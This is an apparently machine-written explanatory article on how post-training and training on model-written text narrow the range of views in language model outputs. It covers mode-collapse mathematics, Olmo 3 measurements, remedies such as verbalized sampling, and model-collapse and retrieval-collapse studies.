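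The census does not show a general trend towards conformity, though. Across 58 models from six major providers, later releases had somewhat lower surprisal (a correlation of −0.27 with release order). But model size also varied between releases. Google's sequence, for instance, runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash. When Parikh separated small models from flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still became more conformist. DeepSeek fluctuated, and Claude reversed direction, rising from 1.00 for Opus 4.5 to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, although other recent Claude models stayed close to the consensus. A developer's choices for a particular release seem to matter more than its release date.

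### A protocol for monitoring outputs

These studies collected or compared their models after the fact, with different prompts and measures. A monitoring programme that started now could avoid most of their problems by following the same steps for every release.

1. Fix the questions and their wording. Most should have several defensible answers, like the question about inflation, but some should be settled questions on which models ought to agree. Ask each one in several ways taken from real requests. When new questions become necessary, add them as a separate set and keep asking the old ones, as Parikh did when the census grew from 31 prompts to 96. Keep some questions private, because developers can train on a public list.

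2. Record exactly which system answered. That includes the version, date, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and access to search. In 25 models that let Parikh switch off step-by-step reasoning, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the normal settings and 2.10 without reasoning, so a new default could look like a new trend. A requested setting may also have no effect: 47 of the 105 models gave equally varied answers when Parikh asked for a temperature of zero. Even release dates need care. Wright and colleagues date GPT-3.5 Turbo to November 2022, but the version they used came out in January 2024.

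3. Compare like with like. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found less variety of grammar and vocabulary in news paragraphs from newer models than in those from older ones. But the older models were base models and the newer ones were post-trained. The difference could come from post-training, from the prompts or from the passage of time. A tracker should follow flagships and small models as separate series, and test each with and without search.

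4. Collect repeated answers in fresh conversations. A sample of 50 will miss a viewpoint with a 5% share about 8% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1%. Keep repeats of one wording apart from answers to different wordings, because the first measure random variation and the second also measure how the model responds to phrasing.

5. Freeze the judge and its instructions, and relabel all the stored answers if either has to change.

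6. Equalise coverage and check for effects of length. Repeat the analysis on answers of similar length, and report the number of viewpoints in a typical single answer next to the number across all answers. If only the first has grown, users are getting fuller answers but not more varied ones. For embedding measures, check that the software reads the whole answer. The embedding model that Patel and colleagues used ignores everything after about the first 200 words unless researchers change its default setting.

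7. Report diversity within models, between models and in the pool. Calculate the last two once for a constant group of providers and once for every provider then on the market. The constant group shows whether existing companies' models are converging, and the full group shows the effect of newcomers.

8. Measure a human or search reference on the same questions, and repeat it on a schedule. Gude and colleagues did this with New York Times articles from 2023 and 2025, which had hardly changed, so a shift in human news writing can't explain their result. Wright and colleagues searched on a single day, 1 January 2026. If model-written pages fill the web, the diversity of search results could fall, and the gap between models and search would close without any improvement in the models. An archive of the original search results would reveal this.

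9. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling questions as well as answers. A thousand answers about ten objects still cover only ten objects. Split one model's answers at random into two halves and measure the divergence between them, which gives the difference to expect when nothing has changed. Parikh did this with 41 models tested in July and again in September and October. The average divergence between the two dates was 0.031 bits, compared with 0.028 between random halves, so the models' answers had barely moved.

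10. Test for an abrupt change at each version date. Sample shortly before and after the change, and keep testing the old version for as long as the company offers it. Sample between releases too, in case a company changes a model without announcing it.

A permutation test is a simple way to carry out the last step. Suppose a chatbot blames inflation on the money supply in 30 of 50 answers before an update and 40 of 50 after it. A program splits all 100 answers at random into two groups of 50 and records the difference between the groups. If it repeats this thousands of times, about 5% of the splits will produce a difference at least as large as the real one. That is weak evidence of a change if inflation was the only question. On a panel of 155 topics, about eight would show a difference this unusual by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of topics.

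### Tracking already under way

Some researchers already run parts of such a system. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, which repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues. It has detected changes in company policy, including some the companies never announced. But AI Watchman tracks refusals, and a model that stops refusing a question may still offer only one view of it.

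*Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes sampling a chatbot's answers on sensitive topics at intervals and using a statistical test to detect shifts. The method is mainly meant to catch a company steering a model's politics through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message. The test takes little work because it needs no list of viewpoints, but it flags any shift, so people still have to determine whether the answers became narrower, broader or just different.

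PyCon DE & PyData's *Tracking Knowledge Diversity in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a conference talk that presented an open-source framework for tracking the range of knowledge in model answers. Parikh proposes running the one-word census on every new release and has published the prompts, code and transcripts. The transcripts matter because companies withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer query them. Parikh also predicts that, now that the census is public, new models will give more varied answers, or use "serendipity" less often, than the earlier trend implies. Later rounds of the census can test this prediction.

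## How post-training narrows outputs

A base model usually gives more varied answers than the chatbot that a developer builds from it. Post-training makes the chatbot useful, so developers can't simply skip it. Its stages affect variety in different ways.

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. This narrows the model's outputs when the examples are less varied than the text the base model learned from, which is likely if one or two older models wrote them all. The method itself does not favour narrowness. If half the examples blame inflation on the money supply and half on supply shocks, a model that imitates them perfectly will give each explanation half the time.

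Preference optimisation trains a chatbot using comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and training then raises the chatbot's average score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but adjusts the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers directly, without a separate reward model. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths, where a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Unlike imitation, which trains a model to match a set of answers, these later methods train it to score highly, which it can do by giving one good answer every time.

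### The optimum of reward maximisation

Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this training, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. With no other constraint, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* pointed out in 2022 that the standard objective therefore collapses the distribution. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

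J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the two distributions diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the change.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't increase J. The derivative of J must therefore be the same constant, c, for every answer:

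r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers have equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same, whatever the value of β. If their rewards differ, a smaller β shifts the ratio further toward the better answer. Between two answers that started out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one 2.7 times as likely when β is 0.1. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the same gap makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely.

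"Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one or a few answers. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum is unique and that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that collapse is impossible. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more convincing. It attributes the pressure towards collapse to reward maximisation and treats the penalty as a restraint whose strength developers have to tune. "Designed" in GX-Chen's title refers to common settings in which the penalty is too weak, so that even perfect training would end in collapse.

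A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model can keep a rare answer rare even when it earns a higher reward. In one of GX-Chen's simulations, a rare answer had a reward of 1 and a more common one had a reward of 0.75. The rare answer became the more likely of the two only when β, the strength of the penalty, fell below about 0.13. A strong penalty also preserves more of the starting model's bad answers.

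Real training can narrow a model further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with ordinary penalties ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because 1 remains more likely at the optimum when the rewards are equal.

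### Typicality bias

The formula leaves equally good answers in their original proportions, but this changes if raters give higher scores to text that feels familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. They draw on psychological research in which people found familiar, easily processed statements more likeable and believable.

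They write the reward as an answer's true value plus a bonus for being typical, and measure typicality by the answer's log probability under the base model:

r(y) = v(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here v is the true value and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum adds a factor of e^(α ln π₀(y)/β), which is π₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(v(y)/β)

Suppose a base model gives three equally good explanations of inflation in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6:

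| Explanation | Before | Share to the power 6 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money supply | 50% | 0.015625 | 95.2% |
| Supply shocks | 30% | 0.000729 | 4.4% |
| Company pricing | 20% | 0.000064 | 0.4% |

The effective number of explanations at order 1 falls from 2.80 to 1.23, although no rater thought the money supply was the better explanation. Lowering the temperature to one sixth would have the same effect. In this simple example, a temperature of 6 would restore the original shares, but a real chatbot would write nonsense at that setting.

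In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang's team tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer in each pair was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

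These estimates can't go directly into the exponent because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of its effect. Answers with equal correctness ratings can also differ in other ways. Predictable prose may be easier to follow, in which case part of the supposed bias is a reasonable preference for clear writing.

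### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of diversity at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version, or checkpoint, after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions, and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

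The checkpoints belong to three lines trained from the same base model. The Think models, which reason step by step before answering, were first trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its imitation stage and were trained to imitate about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines were then trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning only.

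| Line | Change after imitation | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity, which is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 completely dissimilar ones, and 16 from the final Think and Instruct models were as diverse as about 1.8.

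Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss came during imitation, and DPO removed little more. Instruct regained some variety from its broader examples, then lost it again during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but the two sets of examples differed in more than their number of sources. For instance, the Instruct examples left out the reasoning steps and included tasks that involve calling software tools. The study therefore can't show how much an additional source would help.

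Parikh's one-word census also points to imitation. In the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after imitation. It was 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first rise comes from learning to answer a question at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the leading answers directly, the base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, and imitation didn't raise that figure. Imitation seems mostly to have made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked first.

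Rater bias can't directly explain a loss that happens before the model trains on any preference data. It may still contribute indirectly, because the models that wrote the training examples had already been through post-training. Some of Instruct's preference pairs also came from a GPT judge, so Olmo 3 doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This looks surprising because their training had no KL penalty, so perfect optimisation would leave only the answers with the highest reward. Training evidently stopped far short of that optimum, and a reward for correct code has little bearing on how a model writes a story. The models also improved less than Think, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school maths problems compared with Think's 93%. Some tasks showed much larger losses of diversity than the average. On everyday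 instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity.

### Varied wording and contested questions

A reader could easily miss the narrowing because the wording often became more varied. On story prompts, Think's length-adjusted score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

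On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think and Instruct each lost 78% of their semantic diversity. The share of viewpoints lost could differ, because embeddings are poor at separating a claim from its denial. In a test for contradiction, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think was expressing different positions or was just inconsistent. Semantic diversity would also fall if a model replaced one-sided answers with balanced ones, much as Llama 2 did in the study by Lake and colleagues.

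Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the trained weights rather than in the reasoning format. Their figures support this for PRISM, where diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The extra diversity may not be worth having, since summary quality fell sharply on at least one other summarisation task.

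### Removing errors or losing good answers

Some of the variety lost in post-training is variety among wrong answers. To separate this from lost variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity once among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. Suppose the first figure falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after post-training and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. Diversity has fallen by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers, so half of the loss is genuine narrowing and the other half is lost variety among mistakes.

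| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

On the school maths problems, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and Think in 93%. A majority vote over 16 attempts added about 24 points to the base model's accuracy but almost nothing to Think's, because Think's attempts were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, since repeated attempts mostly repeat the mistake when a model's most likely answer is wrong.

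This method needs an answer key, so it doesn't work on PRISM. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the loss on contested questions came from dropping incoherent replies and how much from dropping defensible views.

### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling, the remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues, needs no further training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user or developer asks for five, each with its probability. The most likely reply to this request is a varied set, even if the most likely reply to the ordinary request is always the same joke. *Verbalized Sampling* tested this against asking for one answer at a time and asking for a plain list. The scores are average embedding distances, as percentages:

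| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters agreed that the method increased variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of the jokes at 1.83 when requested one at a time, 2.93 when requested as a plain list, and 3.01 when requested as a list with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

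For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern for simple questions with many valid answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for all answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking for probabilities may matter more for poems and stories, where it raised the plain list's score by 17 to 20%, compared with 6% for jokes.

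Longer replies cost more and take more time, and weaker models may write worse. GPT-4.1-mini's story quality score fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. Factual accuracy did not fall, with the top answer correct 33% of the time, compared with 31% for direct requests.

The mathematical argument for the method shows that a model could reproduce the base model's distribution if it output the right probabilities, but doesn't show that it will output them. Even if the model fully recovered that distribution, an explanation of inflation that was rare in the base model would still be rare. Developers can broaden each answer by showing all five explanations. If they pick one at random instead, answers will differ between users, but each user will still see only one explanation.

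Another method varies the language the model reasons in. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages broadens the cultural knowledge and values in the answers.

### Changing the reward

Developers can also change what preference training rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving rare good answers a bonus that cancels their disadvantage. The developer sets a quality threshold and finds z, the answer above it that the starting model gives most often. Every other answer above the threshold then receives the reward

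r(z) + β ln[π₀(z)/π₀(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π₀(y) and makes all the good answers equally likely. In the inflation example, with β at 0.1, supply shocks would get a bonus of 0.05 and company pricing 0.09, and each explanation would make up a third of the answers.

The gains in practice were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests and counted how many distinct answers it gave to each test prompt. The count was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after standard methods, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the bonus, depending on the form of the penalty. The margin of error was about 0.25, so only 4.6 was clearly higher. Embedding diversity fell by a similar amount under every method. The bonus didn't seem to reduce quality, because a separate reward model scored the resulting answers higher than those from standard training.

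Making texts equally likely can leave some viewpoints more likely than others. The money supply explanation will still appear in more answers than the company pricing one if there are more good ways to phrase it. The threshold can also exclude an unusual argument that raters marked down for being unfamiliar. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related change, dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that training makes answers likely in proportion to their reward.

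### Broader examples and more varied raters

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity not to take their training examples from only one or two models. In Olmo 3, however, Instruct kept 62% of the base model's diversity after imitation and Think only 38%, yet Instruct finished with slightly less diversity than Think. Broader examples will probably preserve diversity only if the preference stage doesn't undo their effect.

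Recruiting raters from more varied populations has a similar limitation. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely, and 60% of raters prefer the first. A standard reward model, which converts the odds of winning a comparison into a difference in reward, gives the first explanation an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that explanation's odds by 58, so it appears in about 98% of answers. The explanation preferred by the other 40% of raters appears in only about 2%, even though their ratings were in the data.

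At β = 1, the same calculation would give the explanations 60% and 40% of the answers, matching the raters. But a penalty that strong would also keep more of the starting model's errors. Alternatively, the developer can learn a separate reward for each group of raters, but then has to decide which group's reward applies to a given user, or how to combine the groups in one answer.

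## When models learn from model-written text

Post-training narrows the range of views a model expresses, and the loss could grow if the next model trains partly on that model's text. Some of the articles and posts a model writes enter a training set, and the next model learns from a finite sample of that set. If a view happens to be missing from the sample, the new model doesn't learn it and won't pass it on in its own writing.

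### How chance removes rare views

Suppose 1% of the texts about inflation blame government deficits. If the next model learns from 100 texts chosen at random, the probability that none of them blames deficits is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the view can disappear by chance. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the view's expected share doesn't fall, because in some samples it appears two or three times. But once its share reaches zero, it stays there if the models learn only from one another.

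To follow the loss over many generations, measure diversity by H, the probability that two randomly drawn texts disagree (one minus the sum of squared shares). Assume that each model reproduces the shares in its training data exactly and writes n texts, and that the next model learns from those n texts alone. Now draw a text from the new batch, put it back and draw again. With probability 1/n the same text comes up twice, and it can't disagree with itself. Any two different texts are independent draws from the previous generation's views, so they disagree with probability H. The expected diversity of the new batch is therefore

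H × (1 − 1/n)

With 100 texts per generation, diversity falls by 1% each time, and 37% is left after 100 generations. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, derives the same kind of decay for variants of a gene.

Much less diversity is lost if old texts stay in the training set. If the pool starts with n human texts and grows by n model-written ones per generation, it holds t + 1 equal batches after step t. Two draws both come from the newest batch with probability 1/(t + 1)², and they then pick the same text with probability 1/n. All other pairs of draws disagree as often as before. The expected loss at step t is therefore 1/(n(t + 1)²) of the remaining diversity. For n = 100, the losses are about 0.25%, 0.11%, 0.06% and so on, and they add up to less than 0.65% however long the process runs.

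| What the next model learns from | Expected loss at step t | Diversity left after 100 steps (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The newest batch only, always n texts | 1/n | 37% |
| The newest batch only, but n texts larger each time | 1/(n(t + 1)) | 96% |
| All batches so far | 1/(n(t + 1)²) | 99.4% |

These figures cover only sampling noise, not any bias that a model adds when it writes, for instance because of its post-training. Suppose 60% of texts blame the money supply and 40% blame supply shocks, and every model raises the odds of the more common explanation to the power 1.1. With full replacement, the share blaming the money supply reaches 74% after 10 generations and 94% after 20, even with unlimited samples. With accumulation, it reaches only about 65% after 100. The effect of the bias at step t then shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1), but the sum of these terms has no upper limit. Keeping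 old text therefore limits the damage from sampling noise but only slows a steady bias.

### Replacement and accumulation in trained models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the first well-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then had it generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process. They tracked perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

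The later models predicted real Wikipedia text worse than the first one did. They produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and some that it would never have produced. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with something "translated into more than 100 languages". When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

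Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. Their language experiment is weaker evidence for either than its fame suggests. In their 2025 position paper on model collapse, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, so the experiment combined the effects of chance with a push towards typical text.

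Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old data don't disappear when new data arrive. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to them. Test error rose when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. Because accumulation also gives later models more text, the researchers ran a control like the middle row of the table, with purely model-written collections that grew at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the old stories didn't come only from having more text.

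*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) supports this mathematically. It shows that, for a large family of statistical models, accumulation keeps the error within a factor of π²/6 (about 1.64) of the error from real data alone, no matter how many generations follow. That factor is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, the same series as in the diversity calculation but with its first term included.

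A model's outputs can narrow even when its average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a model to generate celebrity faces. With accumulation, its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but it no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. Minority explanations of inflation are more like glasses than like major features, so they could disappear too.

### Which assumptions match practice

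Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on the accumulation study, consider full replacement highly unrealistic because nobody deletes the text already on the internet after training a model. They expect real and synthetic text to accumulate together while the share of real text falls. Developers may also train on only a sample of the growing pool. In experiments with this kind of sampling, test error seems to level off, although when the position paper appeared, nobody had proved that it must.

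Training on a sample of the pool could matter a great deal for rare views. If each model learns from 100 texts drawn from the growing pool on inflation, the pool keeps about 99% of its diversity, but any one model has a roughly 37% chance of missing the deficits explanation. When a model misses it, the explanation stays in the pool but doesn't reach the people who ask that model.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will not grow catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare real content at an unknown rate. They also calculate that, in the simplest replacement model, developers with about a quadrillion tokens of public text could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This is reassuring about language as a whole, but less so about an obscure question, where the relevant number is how many texts address that question, which may be a few dozen.

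*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a seemingly more pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the results on accumulation, because error can stay within a fixed limit and still end up higher than it would have with human data alone.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses a formula from the genetics of migration to estimate how much new human text is enough to preserve diversity. If each generation learns from a large number of model-written texts and m new human ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the human source. The result depends on the number of human texts, not their share of the total. One human text per generation preserves 67% of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether there are a thousand model-written texts or a billion.

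Rare views need far more human texts. A view found in one text in a thousand has only a 63% chance of appearing among 1,000 of them. The texts also have to be on the right subject, because human essays about football won't preserve a neglected theory of inflation. Gilestro simulated ten topics with a fixed amount of real data. When all of it went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount covered all ten.

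Gilestro's sequence models lost variety more slowly than this arithmetic predicts because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. It fell from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was real.

A model can even learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). In the networks of models it analyzes, collapse depends on whether the text comes, directly or through other models, from sources that have lost access to stable data.

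People also choose which model-written texts to publish, and Riis treats this selection separately from chance. If people publish whatever the models typically produce, the public record settles into patterns that a simple model can reproduce. If they select for quality, correctness or novelty, richer structure can survive. But selection can also narrow the record. When Riis trained a simple word-sequence model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and kept only text the model could continue fluently, the results became more repetitive.

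### An ecosystem of several models

One model might preserve what another loses. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with OPT-125m and GPT-2. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. After training, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds.

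The single model began with the best perplexity because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Its average was the best only over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, the group of four copies had the best average for both OPT and GPT-2. The group of 16 started badly and improved. With a larger, 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but made little difference to the best number of models.

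Part of the benefit may come from giving each model less data, since a small amount of bad text does less harm than a large amount. Hodel and West's follow-up tests suggest that this doesn't explain everything. A bigger limitation is that they measured diversity as the effective number of models, which they fixed in advance, and measured the outcome as average perplexity. The study therefore doesn't show how many different claims each group could still produce after ten rounds.

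Commercial models also train on overlapping parts of the web, and Parikh's one-word census showed how alike their answers can be. If their answers are that similar on other questions, ten commercial models may protect against collapse no better than a few of the models in this experiment.

### Worse text or fewer views

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, and a view can almost vanish without affecting that score. Suppose one model gives the deficits explanation its correct share of 1%, while its successor gives it 0.1% and raises the other explanations in proportion. The successor's average prediction error, measured in log probability, is higher by

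0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) − 0.99 × ln(0.999/0.99)

or 0.014 per article. Perplexity spreads this over every token, so for articles of 500 tokens it would rise by about 0.003%. No one would notice such a change, although the view has lost nine tenths of its share. Equally, a model that starts making grammatical mistakes could have much worse perplexity and still express every view.

A few studies come closer to measuring viewpoints. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) tracked how the political lean of model-written text changed across generations. The lean could grow stronger, grow weaker or reverse, depending on the initial lean of the human data. More varied meaning in the human data was associated with less deterioration, while more varied vocabulary was associated with more. However, the direction of a lean doesn't show how many arguments remain on either side.

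Rewriting can even make a collection of texts more varied. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), AI rewrites of single articles raised the average embedding distance where news coverage was fairly uniform, but lowered it where coverage was already varied. The rewrites also dropped information. DeepSeek-V3.2 left out named entities, such as people and organisations, at more than twice the rate of human journalists adapting the same material. A collection can therefore score as more diverse even when each article contains less information.

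### How much of the web models have written

How much this matters outside the laboratory depends partly on how much model-written text there is. The best estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for language models, and ran an AI-writing detector on them. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so they estimated both error rates, partly from pages archived before 2022, and corrected for them.

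In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. But the text was unevenly spread:

| Pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
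| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5% |

In *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center used one of the same detectors on 490,000 English-language pages and found signs of AI authorship on only about one in ten .com pages in 2026. The two studies cover different months and may differ in how much AI editing they count. Still, the threefold gap between them suggests that the true level is less certain than Visokay and colleagues' narrow range of 22.9 to 24.4% implies. Both studies find far more AI text on .com sites than on .edu or .gov sites.

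The share is higher among new pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release, but this figure covers only pages with a publication date, which Pew found on just 10 to 15% of pages.

A web where a quarter of the pages contain AI text is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. The share in training data may differ, because developers filter what they collect. AI-edited text can also keep its author's viewpoint, for example when an economist uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of an unusual argument. New subjects are more exposed to narrowing than old ones. People wrote about the inflation of the 1970s long before language models existed, but models may write many of the first pages about a price shock in 2027.

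### When models retrieve model-written pages

Model-written pages can also affect answers through search, and could undo the gain in diversity that Wright and colleagues found from retrieval.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 questions and ten web pages for each. They gradually added up to 20 articles per question that GPT-5-nano had assembled from those pages and optimised for search engines. When the new articles made up half of the pool, they accounted for 68% or 76% of the top ten results, depending on the ranking software. When they made up two thirds of the pool, they accounted for about 80%. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 67% and 71%.

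Yu and colleagues call this a severe collapse in source diversity. But they classified pages by who wrote them, not by what they claimed, and articles assembled from the originals may repeat much of their content. The accuracy test couldn't detect a lost viewpoint either, because it compared each answer with a reference answer.

*RAG Collapse*, by two researchers at the search-marketing firm Graphite, measures changes in the answers themselves. In each round of its simulations, a model answered a question ten times using a set of web pages. The model then expanded one or more of those answers into articles, which joined or replaced the pages for the next round. For questions that ask for a list, such as the best restaurants in a city, the researchers counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same items. For other questions, they did so when the answers in every pair they checked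 were paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. The answers didn't collapse when the researchers left out the model's own articles.

In the most realistic version, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. GPT-5.2's answers to list questions had collapsed in 7% of cases at the start and 74% at the end. In another version, which replaced one page per round, the researchers asked for the best Twitch streamers. GPT-5.2 at first named some streamers in all ten answers and others in only two. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the answers was now in all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone.

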